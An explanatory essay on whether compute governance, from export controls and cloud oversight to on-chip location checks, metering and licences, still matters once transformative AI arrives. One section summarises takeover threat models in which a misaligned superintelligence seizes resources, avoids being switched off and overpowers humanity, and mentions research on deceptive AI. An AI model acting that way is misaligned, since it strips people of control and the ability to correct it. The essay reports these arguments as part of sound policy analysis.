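# Whether Compute Governance Still Matters After Transformative AI Arrives

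## What compute governance is and what counts as arrival

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that developers need to train and run it. Most of that power comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Governments already practise compute governance by subsidising domestic chip factories, restricting exports of advanced chips and attaching legal duties to very large training runs. Some researchers also want to build governance features into the chips themselves, so that a chip could, for instance, report its location or stop working without authorisation.

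Because such features take years to develop, much of the debate about them concerns whether they will be ready before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. Judging them by that deadline presupposes an answer to whether they would still be worth having if they arrived later.

### Why chips became a lever

Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to build an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern, and later proposals build on that argument. The paper credits Hwang (2018) as among the first to see the importance of compute.

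Their case rests on four properties of compute. Large-scale AI work is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading model in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Officials can count chips, whose speed and memory are published, but talent has no comparable unit. Finally, very few firms make the chips. In early 2024 Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only ASML builds.

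Data and algorithms are harder to control than computing hardware. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is also a file that an employee can leak or a hacker can steal.

Compute governance is useful partly because the amount of compute affects what AI can do. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute used for notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, because developers found that using more of it reliably produced better systems. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced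 as of 2023, so rules for these chips can leave ordinary computing alone.

Compute governance has limits. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what runs inside it, and training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The supply chain is concentrated now, but Sastry and colleagues say that could change.

### Chip sales, data centres and the chips themselves

People often run together three things that can exist separately.

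The most familiar form of compute governance is rules on who may buy chips. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it tightened the rules a year later. These controls apply at the point of sale and give officials little information about what happens to the chips afterwards. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

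Oversight of data centres and cloud services covers how chips are used. Most AI developers rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out already record chip-hours and power draw for billing. A government can require those companies to check who their customers are and report very large jobs, and it can send inspectors. It can also regulate developers directly. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

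O'Gara and colleagues define hardware-enabled mechanisms as ways to serve a policy goal through functions built into the hardware that runs AI systems. That hardware may be the AI chip itself, or a network card or switch beside it. Some mechanisms may need only new firmware that uses security features the chip already has.

Export rules and cloud oversight don't need a mechanism of this kind. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes controlling the movement of AI hardware from modifying its design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty measures by readiness, and lists export controls, cloud access controls and physical inspection as usable now and on-chip metering as still requiring research. But these mechanisms could strengthen the older tools. For example, chips that reported their location might have exposed the Malaysian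 scheme.

### What the mechanisms do

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known site sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server uses the delay to calculate the maximum distance between them. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. An exporter could use this to confirm that a chip is outside China without learning which building it is in.

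Attestation is a signed report of what a chip is and what it runs. The chip holds a private key and uses it to sign measurements, such as the identity of its firmware. An outsider with the matching public key can check that the report came from that device and that nobody altered it. Nvidia built a version of this into the H100 for commercial reasons, to protect customers who share a cloud.

Workload metering counts how much computing a chip does, in operations or clock cycles, and signs the total. Adding up the totals from every chip in a training run would show whether the run crossed a legal threshold. Regulators currently rely on developers' self-reported figures.

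Limits on linking chips work because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data at high speed. In one design, the "fixed set", the chips in a pod communicate at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside it. The owner can still use the pod for smaller jobs, but it works poorly for the largest training runs.

The strictest mechanism is a licence, a cryptographic permit that lets a chip do a set amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it slows down or stops until the owner obtains another. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1 percent of its normal performance.

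Location checks, attestation and metering provide information, and people decide how to respond. A link limit or a licence restricts the computation directly, which makes it a stronger control but also gives whoever controls it more power to abuse.

### Training and inference

AI developers use compute for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which is running the model once it is trained. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but a popular model answers millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference.

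The estimates behind that judgement are old (Google's figure of 60 percent covers 2019 to 2021), and developers have since found that a model often does better when it uses more compute for each answer. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Lennart Heim of RAND and the author Chris Miller, discusses what this growth in inference means for export controls. Companies also use inference compute internally when they set copies of their own models to write code or plan experiments. A rule that covers only training compute misses all of this, and a developer can evade it by shifting work from training to inference to stay below the threshold.

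### Transformative AI, and why its arrival is hard to date

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a wider term than "artificial general intelligence" because a system that lacks many human abilities could still cause such a transition if it were good enough at, say, scientific research.

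Because that definition left a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of several ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Or it could drive the transition itself, as a surveillance technology or an autonomous weapon. He called even this version "far from precise".

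In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition underestimate the scale of change it describes, taking it for something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or either world war.

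This kind of definition makes arrival hard to date because it identifies transformative AI by its effects, and such large effects take time to show. Muehlhauser notes that the effects may be more or less "locked in" well before anyone feels them. AI could also become transformative by one route on Karnofsky's list years before another, with AI scientists arriving long before AI does most jobs. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), compared the available definitions and found it far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* instead requires significant and irreversible change across all of society, and irreversibility is, if anything, harder to observe as it happens.

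Arrival is best understood as the period when the first transformative systems come into use. People disagree about whether that period will last a moment or years.

### The deadline argument

The argument that chip mechanisms must be ready before transformative AI has three steps:

1. Hardware-enabled mechanisms take years to design and to spread.
2. Transformative AI may come sooner than that.
3. A mechanism that comes later is useless.

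Step 1 is sound for anything that needs a new chip design. A commenter in the forum thread *Compute is centralized and thus lets room for compute governance* says that someone has to develop the mechanism, governments have to agree to it, and manufacturers have to put it on their latest chips, which then take several years to dominate the compute in use. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for sufficiently wide deployment. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, so a programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) similarly says that nobody can quickly rework a chip design to secure AI hardware against Chinese compromise. The step is weaker where a firmware update would be enough, and it does not apply to export rules or cloud oversight. Another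 participant in the thread replies that monitoring big training runs doesn't require an on-chip mechanism.

Step 2 is only the claim that transformative AI may come first, which is hard to deny. The thread assumes it will arrive before 2030, which would be ahead of the entire schedule. Karnofsky was far more cautious in 2016. He thought very high uncertainty was the only defensible position, but still gave at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

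The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that mechanisms that arrive late are useless, which usually goes unargued. Without it, someone can accept the first two steps and still want the mechanisms built. The commenter who raised the problem of lead times says only that large parts of compute governance will probably take longer to yield meaningful results, which is compatible with their being valuable when they come. O'Gara and colleagues start from the same long lead times and conclude that researchers should begin early, so that governments have tools to adopt or decline as the risks become clearer.

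Compute governance could have four roles after transformative AI arrives, and a mechanism might come too late for one role but in time for another.

- Limiting proliferation means keeping the abilities of the first transformative systems from spreading to every state or criminal group that wants them, for example by tracing where chips have gone.
- Verifying agreements means letting rivals check each other's promises. O'Gara and colleagues describe the danger without such checks: each side suspects the other of cheating and races ahead so as not to fall behind.
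- Governing inference-heavy deployment means seeing, and perhaps deciding, who runs AI on a very large scale. One copy of a model needs little compute and is hard to find, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can still reveal who has the largest capacity for inference.
- Constraining AI-driven research means limiting the chips available to AI systems that work on better AI, and so deliberately slowing that work while other uses continue. Sastry and colleagues discuss a blunter instrument for the whole field, a public reserve that would buy up most of the leading chips and release them at a chosen pace.

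There are three positions on whether these roles would survive arrival. One is that the first transformative systems settle who is in control, so mechanisms finished afterwards cannot change the outcome. Another is that control remains unsettled for as long as AI work needs chips, because whoever can count or withhold the chips keeps some power over the work. The third is that chip controls weaken regardless of when transformative AI arrives, because the hardware needed for any given capability keeps getting cheaper.

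## The case that the first transformative systems settle control

If the first transformative systems settle who is in control, mechanisms that arrive late would be useless, as the last step of the deadline argument claims. Some people who hold this view expect a government or a company to end up in control. Others expect an AI to take control from everyone, including the people who built it.

### A government or company wins

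The case for a human winner rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It treats the claim that AI could give a superpower such an advantage as a thesis that needs its own defence, because people who make the familiar argument that the United States must beat China to powerful AI take it for granted.

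Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended this thesis in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He imagines superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists, working as billions of automated researchers and making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

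He doesn't think nuclear weapons would save the loser. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If AI improves fast enough, he writes, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since the leader might shut down a rival's forces by hacking before putting its own AI to wide use.

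To get from here to the conclusion that late chip mechanisms are useless, four things have to be true:

1. One government or company has a large enough lead when transformative AI arrives.
2. AI research then widens that lead faster than rivals can copy or steal the results.
3. The leader can turn better AI into power over its rivals before they stop it.
4. From then on the leader has no need of chip rules, and nobody else can impose them.

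Aschenbrenner didn't take the initial lead for granted. He expected Western laboratories to have better algorithms, perhaps giving them the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he thought their security was so poor that China could steal those algorithms, or steal the finished model and start its own round of automated research. He also thought China could make adequate chips with older equipment and build power stations faster than the United States. He therefore spent much of the essay warning that the lead may vanish. Someone who accepts this warning but doubts that laboratories will tighten their security has reason to expect no winner.

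The claim that the lead will widen depends partly on whether automated research can speed up without more chips, itself a large question. Kokotajlo (2019), in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, also describes critics who argue from history that the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. The Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few countries, but there were always several, and they kept each other in check. Inventions spread by trade and theft, and weaker countries could form coalitions against the strongest.

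Kokotajlo thinks one project could still pull away, even if AI improves gradually. The critics' condition that a leader must out-invent everybody else looks too strict, because a leader doesn't have to do so if it can read their published work and keep its own secret. Its lead would then depend on secrecy as well as speed, and Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories lacked secrecy.

A project with better AI than its rivals would still have to turn that lead into power over them. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated how large such a project might become. If a project with a budget of a billion dollars became 10,000 times more productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries.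 Christiano thought that a company in this position was much more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

His point about confiscation applies more strongly to a company than to a large state, which already has an army to protect its data centres. For states, the nearest precedent is probably the American nuclear monopoly after 1945. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before Moscow had its own bomb. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry. A third thought a government would probably decline a bet with even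 odds of world dominance and destruction. The United States never tried, so we don't know whether its advantage was decisive, but its restraint shows that a government with a unique weapon may choose not to use it to secure lasting control.

### How long leaders keep a lead

We can roughly estimate the necessary lead from Aschenbrenner's figures. He mostly describes a century of progress in a decade, which is ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the size of the gap in the Gulf War. A three-month lead is worth two and a half years, and armies routinely fight with differences of that size. For three months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at 80 times the normal pace. So "mere months" would be enough only if progress accelerated much more than in that scenario, or if a single capability, such as hacking,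 decided the contest by itself.

Leads between AI companies have been short by this standard. Aschenbrenner recalls that OpenAI seemed far ahead of Google when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, and that Google was a serious competitor a year and a half later. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within a year both Google and Anthropic had announced models that they said beat it on most standard tests. Even an 18-month lead, at ten times the normal pace, would be worth 15 years only if the follower gained no ground in the meantime.

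This history is evidence against any particular company being far ahead when transformative AI arrives, but it is weaker evidence about what happens next. Followers caught up while people did most of the research and took their knowledge with them when they changed employers. If AI systems did the research inside one company, a rival couldn't catch up by hiring its researchers.

Another problem with public rankings is that they cover only released models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, combines results from many tests into one score per model, so it can show when one company's released model overtakes another's, but it can't include a model that a company uses only internally. A company might withhold its best system for months because it is still testing the system, fears misuse, or gets more value from using it for research than from selling it. It can also give its own staff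 far more inference compute per task than it sells to customers. The company that appears to be behind may have an unreleased model too, so rankings can overstate or understate the leader's advantage, and some changes at the top may reflect only which company released its model first.

The record is fairly strong evidence against the prediction that one company will win, but much weaker evidence against the prediction that one country will. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* separates the race into compute, models and applications, and estimates that America has about ten times as much compute as China, with the gap growing. The best model can pass from one American company to another without changing that gap.

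### An AI takes control from everyone

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, leaving no human winner. Developers train an AI until it behaves well on the cases they can check, rather than writing its goals into it directly. The goals it ends up with may differ from the ones they intended, in which case the AI is called misaligned.

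Bostrom had warned of a similar danger in *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out his reasoning in three main claims. A superintelligence could take control of every resource on Earth, including humans. Its goals would depend little on its intelligence. A wide range of goals would give it similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

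This argument shares the premise that sufficiently advanced AI can overpower everyone who lacks it before they can respond with the case for a human winner, but it doesn't require one developer to have a large lead over its rivals. If every developer's superintelligence would be misaligned, it hardly matters who builds the first one or how close behind the others are, and anyone who stole the model would face the same danger. The short leads between companies are therefore not evidence against the argument.

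The two arguments also conflict, because a human winner has to keep control of its AI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later assessment of his forecasts, notes that his plan for a government takeover of the leading laboratories depends on several conditions, including controllable AI. It also finds that research on deceptive AI behaviour weakens the case for his optimism about safety.

A critic can also challenge Yudkowsky and Soares on the shared premise. Christiano wrote in 2014 that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with the world of that time, because the world was completely unprepared, but that he would be surprised if this were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. Preparation can include controlling the computing hardware that an AI needs to run.

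If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a measure meant to prevent the catastrophe, such as a licensing scheme for chips, can work only if it is in force before anyone builds a dangerous system. Afterwards, officials would no longer have the power to refuse a licence, and they would not get a second chance to apply what they had learned. Someone in KatjaGrace's discussion had already suggested that an international agreement made in advance might confine the technology to a limited amount of hardware for a time, and MIRI researchers have since drafted an agreement along these lines.

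The deadline is the arrival of the first system that could take over, which may come later than transformative AI. Systems can meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI without being able to overpower humanity. A mechanism that came into force after those systems but before a more dangerous one would still be in time. AI forecasters disagree widely about whether this gap will last weeks or a decade, and nobody can plan on having it.

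### David Manheim's argument from short and long timelines

In a 2025 forum post on chip production policy, David Manheim concluded, without assuming that anyone wins, that such policy is either too late or not very important. If AI takes off quickly, he argued, the location of the chips is already fixed, because policies on factories and power stations take effect over the next decade and not before 2028. If AI develops gradually, adding perhaps 1 to 5 percentage points to annual economic growth by 2030, the technology would spread long before the extra growth gave any country a decisive edge, and the gains would go to whoever used AI best, wherever the chips came from.

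He compared chips to capital, which tends to move to wherever it earns the most. Export controls make moving chips more expensive but can't stop it, and he expected location verification only to add to the expense. Cheap electricity could also make up for inefficient chips. He estimated that chips a quarter as efficient are still good enough for inference in a country where power costs less than a quarter as much.

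Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, replied that timelines aren't simply short or long. He agreed that China could probably catch up a lot in chip manufacturing after 2035, but thought this much less likely before then. He believed export controls matter a great deal if transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2035, and might leave the United States with an advantage afterwards. Cheap energy doesn't help a country that can't get enough chips. A compute lead of two or three years could be decisive if AI speeds up AI development, even without an intelligence explosion, because better AI also helps to design chips and cool data centres.

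He also objected to treating leaky controls as useless. Russia still sells its oil under sanctions, but throughout 2024 and 2025 it had to accept about 15 to 20 dollars a barrel less than the benchmark price. Chip controls likewise aim to keep most of the chips most of the time, so that a country with ten times the compute could, for example, run ten times as many AI agents.

Manheim accepted that he had oversimplified the choice between short and long timelines. He also accepted that chips aren't an ordinary commodity, because a buyer can't really verify afterwards that a chip is free of hidden back doors, so companies in different countries will trust different suppliers. But he held on to much of his argument:

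- On the shortest timelines, he thought that it was too late for decisions about chip production and probably too late for decisions about hardware use. Only the leads of particular companies would matter, and countries would do better to cooperate against loss of control than to fight over hardware.
- On timelines of two to six years, he granted that it matters a lot which companies, in which countries, have the technical lead. But he expected smuggling and leasing through intermediaries to undo most of what an embargo achieved.
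- For a takeoff after 2035, he expected Chinese investment to swamp Western production.

A second commenter, apparently Erich Grunewald, pressed him on how long each kind of control takes to work. In a note added to the post, Manheim credits Grunewald with points that should change its conclusions. Grunewald estimates that controls on the sale of AI chips affect AI systems within one to two years, since a developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them. Controls on chip-making equipment take longer. If governments had imposed them in 2025, they would have begun to affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI systems in about 2030, and might still matter in the 2040s.

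Manheim accepted this schedule but objected that 2030 is too late to help people who expect events to be under way by then. His objection is fair about equipment but not about chips.

They also disagreed about whether owning chips matters when companies can rent them. Grunewald pointed out that the major developers prefer to own their data centres or have exclusive access to a partner's. The United States could probably deny Chinese customers most of the world's rentable compute, and in a conflict any government could seize the chips on its own territory. Manheim wrote that he had "updated substantially towards this view". The note on his post now says that export controls probably would matter, but production policy still would not.

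Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* (2026) responds to the December 2025 decision to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It argues that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may not work and would needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. On this view, short timelines are the best reason to keep the controls, which seems to be the opposite of Manheim's view that short timelines meant chip policy came too late.

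Most of this disagreement arises because each side is discussing a different policy. A new factory takes years to have any effect, but an export rule applies to the next shipment. If transformative AI is two or three years off, new factories will come too late, but export rules and other quick measures will not. If the first systems do settle who is in control, there is more reason to use the quick measures now, because they may affect who leads when those systems arrive.

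### What a winner would still want from chips

If one country gains a decisive advantage, other countries almost by definition can't impose chip rules on it. But the winner may still have a use for such rules.

Situational Awareness gives a good reason to think compute governance would still matter. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. His model is the nuclear arrangement, in which the United States helps other countries with peaceful uses in return for a nonproliferation system that American military power ultimately guarantees. He worries that North Korea or a terrorist group could otherwise use superintelligence to develop new biological weapons. A government with this aim must find out who else can run such systems, and chips are among the few things it could count. Even if it were willing to bomb a secret data centre,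 it would have to find it first. Mechanisms that report where chips are and what they are doing would make that easier, and would be less risky than threatening war each time.

An AI that had taken control might have a similar use for them. Sebastian Hagen, another participant in the 2014 discussion, argued that a dominant AI could contain a rival project by interfering with the rival's hardware, without attacking any humans, particularly if the AI had a large head start in hardware.

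A winner may not need purpose-built mechanisms such as location checks on chips, which add little if its AI can break into any computer or watch every power line. But a decisive military advantage doesn't guarantee those abilities.

If the leader is human, compute governance usually still matters after control is settled, but everyone else loses the ability to use it. A country that hopes to use chip mechanisms to hold the leader to an agreement has to have them in place before the leader pulls away. The leader can keep using them afterwards to limit proliferation, and can order them built into new chips if they weren't ready in time. It clearly could abuse that power.

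A country's victory over its rivals also would not settle who holds control within it. An American victory over China would not decide how much compute an American company may devote to automated research, or whether Congress or the president sets the limit. Chip rules could still affect those decisions, unless the advantage had gone to a company or faction strong enough to ignore its government.

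## The case that control stays open because AI work needs chips

A trained model is a file that does nothing until someone runs it on chips. Each working copy takes up chips that can't do anything else while it runs. A company that wants a thousand AI programmers therefore needs about a hundred times the computing capacity of a company that wants ten, and it needs that capacity for as long as the programmers work. Whoever allocates compute continues to decide how much AI labour each company, army or country has. If this is right, control remains possible after transformative AI arrives, and chips become more important because each one can do more valuable work.

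### More chips mean more AI workers

As Wildeford told Manheim, ten times the compute means ten times as many AI agents, even when both countries' models are equally good. Lennart Heim made the same calculation in an earlier ChinaTalk interview and added that a shortage of chips tends to get worse. A company that can serve one million users instead of ten million collects less data and earns less money, so it can buy fewer chips for its next model.

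Heim later used this point to argue for export controls in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and thought the news would alarm Washington more than it should. He argued that a country short of chips can gather enough for one big training run and still be unable to run the resulting model for many people, just as a manufacturer with few production lines can make a flagship product but not many units of it. Heim put the American advantage in compute at roughly ten to one, which would mean ten times as many "virtual employees" in fields such as drug discovery and logistics. His chart, however, shows 77 percent of compute in the United States and 12 percent in China, which is closer to six and a half to one.

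The Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both had finished models that people wanted to use, but not enough chips to run them. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that after Zhipu released its GLM 4.7 model, demand overwhelmed the company's servers, and it capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of the previous daily number. DeepSeek's service also slows down or fails regularly.

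Estimates of the American lead vary because people count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one, though American chips are also faster on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

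Governments can change these ratios. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* reports another estimate from the Institute for Progress, for chips made in 2026 only. With no chip exports to China, the American advantage in that year's production would be 21 to 49 times. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 could shrink it to 1.2 times. The estimate doesn't account for how Chinese chipmakers would respond, and one year's production is only part of the total. But if the range is even roughly right, officials still have a large say in who gets AI labour.

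### What happens when each task needs more compute

The most detailed work on running costs is *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025). Ord starts from reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. Meanwhile, OpenAI's o1 did much better at hard mathematics when it used more compute on each answer. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can improve performance by the same amount as three to ten times more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the extra inference on every task.

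The first consequence is that a company can run fewer copies of its model. After training, the company can use the same chips to run the model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that they could run "millions" of copies. If each task needs 100 times as much compute, those chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks.

In an invented example, the leader has enough chips to run 1,000,000 copies of a model, and a rival has the same model but a tenth of the chips.

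| Situation | Leader's copies | Rival's copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Each task needs 100 times the compute | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Running costs then fall tenfold | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Running costs fall tenfold again | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 |

Two tenfold reductions in the number of chips needed to run each copy bring back all the lost copies, but if both sides get the same savings, the ratio of the leader's copies to the rival's stays the same. The ratio would rise if the savings came from an algorithm the leader kept secret or a chip only the leader could buy. It would fall if the rival found a saving of its own or used a larger share of its chips to run copies.

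Second, the first human-level systems could be very expensive. Ord gave an example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Suppose a transformative system needs two more advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which would take about 100 times more training compute. If developers got the same gains from inference instead, every task would need 10,000 times more compute, and a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000. Companies would try to use a $1 system for all kinds of jobs, but a $10,000 system might change very little at first, although researchers could study it and officials could see it working.

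Stolen models would also be worth less, because a thief avoids the cost of training but still needs chips to run the model. Ord imagines that training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-5 while inference per task grows a hundredfold. Theft would then save little, since most of the cost would come from running the model at scale. In the second row of the table, a rival that stole the leader's model would get 1,000 copies of it rather than 10,000. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's worry about theft, since China could steal the model without getting an equal workforce. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would also matter somewhat less for the same reason. The need for chips wouldn't stop a thief who needs only a few answers.

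Finally, training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra obligations. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. This is consistent with the estimate he cites, that 10,000 times more inference is worth between 81 and 10,000 times more pre-training. But performance often stops improving after a few tenfold increases in inference, so extra inference can't always make up for less training. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 at about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, also below the threshold, and notes that the model matched the reported performance of o1.

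Most of these consequences depend on companies using the extra inference to serve customers, but Ord also considers what would happen if they used it to train better models. A developer could let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process many times. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched at length before each move, at a time when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. It still reached 3,055, the level of a professional, without any search.

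If this worked for language models, a company could keep much of the improvement and avoid most of the running cost, so the number of copies would recover quickly. Ord thought it far from clear that it would work and noted in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly managed it. The first human-level systems may not be scarce, but the ratio between rivals doesn't depend on whether they are.

### Arrival as a series of steps

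If the first systems are expensive, transformative AI will arrive gradually. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it would enter society as its costs fell, rather than all at once on the day a company released it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a superhuman model might become cheap three or four years after it first appeared. For the price to fall from $10,000 an hour to $1 in that time, it would have to drop by a factor of 10 to 22 every year. If it fell by only a factor of three each year, the same decline would take more than eight years.

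*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) divides arrival into three stages. First, a system with a certain ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people use it widely in their products and work. Large effects on society begin later, and the history of electrification suggests that the gaps between stages can be long. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

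Transformative AI may also bring more than one transformation. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) examine how AI might develop from human level to beyond that of large organisations. They think progress could keep accelerating, in which case society might go through a series of transformations as AI produces breakthroughs in different sciences, rather than a single jump when AI reaches human level.

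In both accounts, a chip rule that comes into force a year after a laboratory builds the first human-level system may still come before most companies can afford to use one, and before a second transformation that matters more than the first. This weakens the claim that late mechanisms are useless, but it doesn't show how much time they would have. Genewein and colleagues expect a series of changes because progress may accelerate, and acceleration would also bring those changes closer together. A mechanism that takes 5.5 to 8 years to develop and deploy might not be ready until several of them have happened.

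Some systems in 2026 could already count as a first step. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and says China should have an equally good one within months. A Lawfare article warns that a model with similar hacking abilities could help a hostile actor attack banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Other AI agents write and test software. AI research is mostly software work, so an agent that can do this on its own might help build its successor.

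These systems are good evidence that some dangerous abilities exist, which is the first of the three stages. They are much weaker evidence of a change as large as the industrial revolution, since a model can be excellent at hacking and still be unable to do most jobs. Someone who dates the arrival of transformative AI by its economic effects can reasonably say it hasn't happened yet. But if it has begun, any chip rule adopted since Mythos is already late. The United States introduced such a rule in November 2026, and the president of the Chinese company Tencent has warned that training of its models will slow down.

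### Overseeing AI while it runs

One objection to this argument is that a country can use chips without owning them, and the November rule addresses it. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad on a large scale. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips another fifth. Official American guidance used to say that export controls didn't apply to renting out computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new rule departs from that guidance.

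The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing capacity. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

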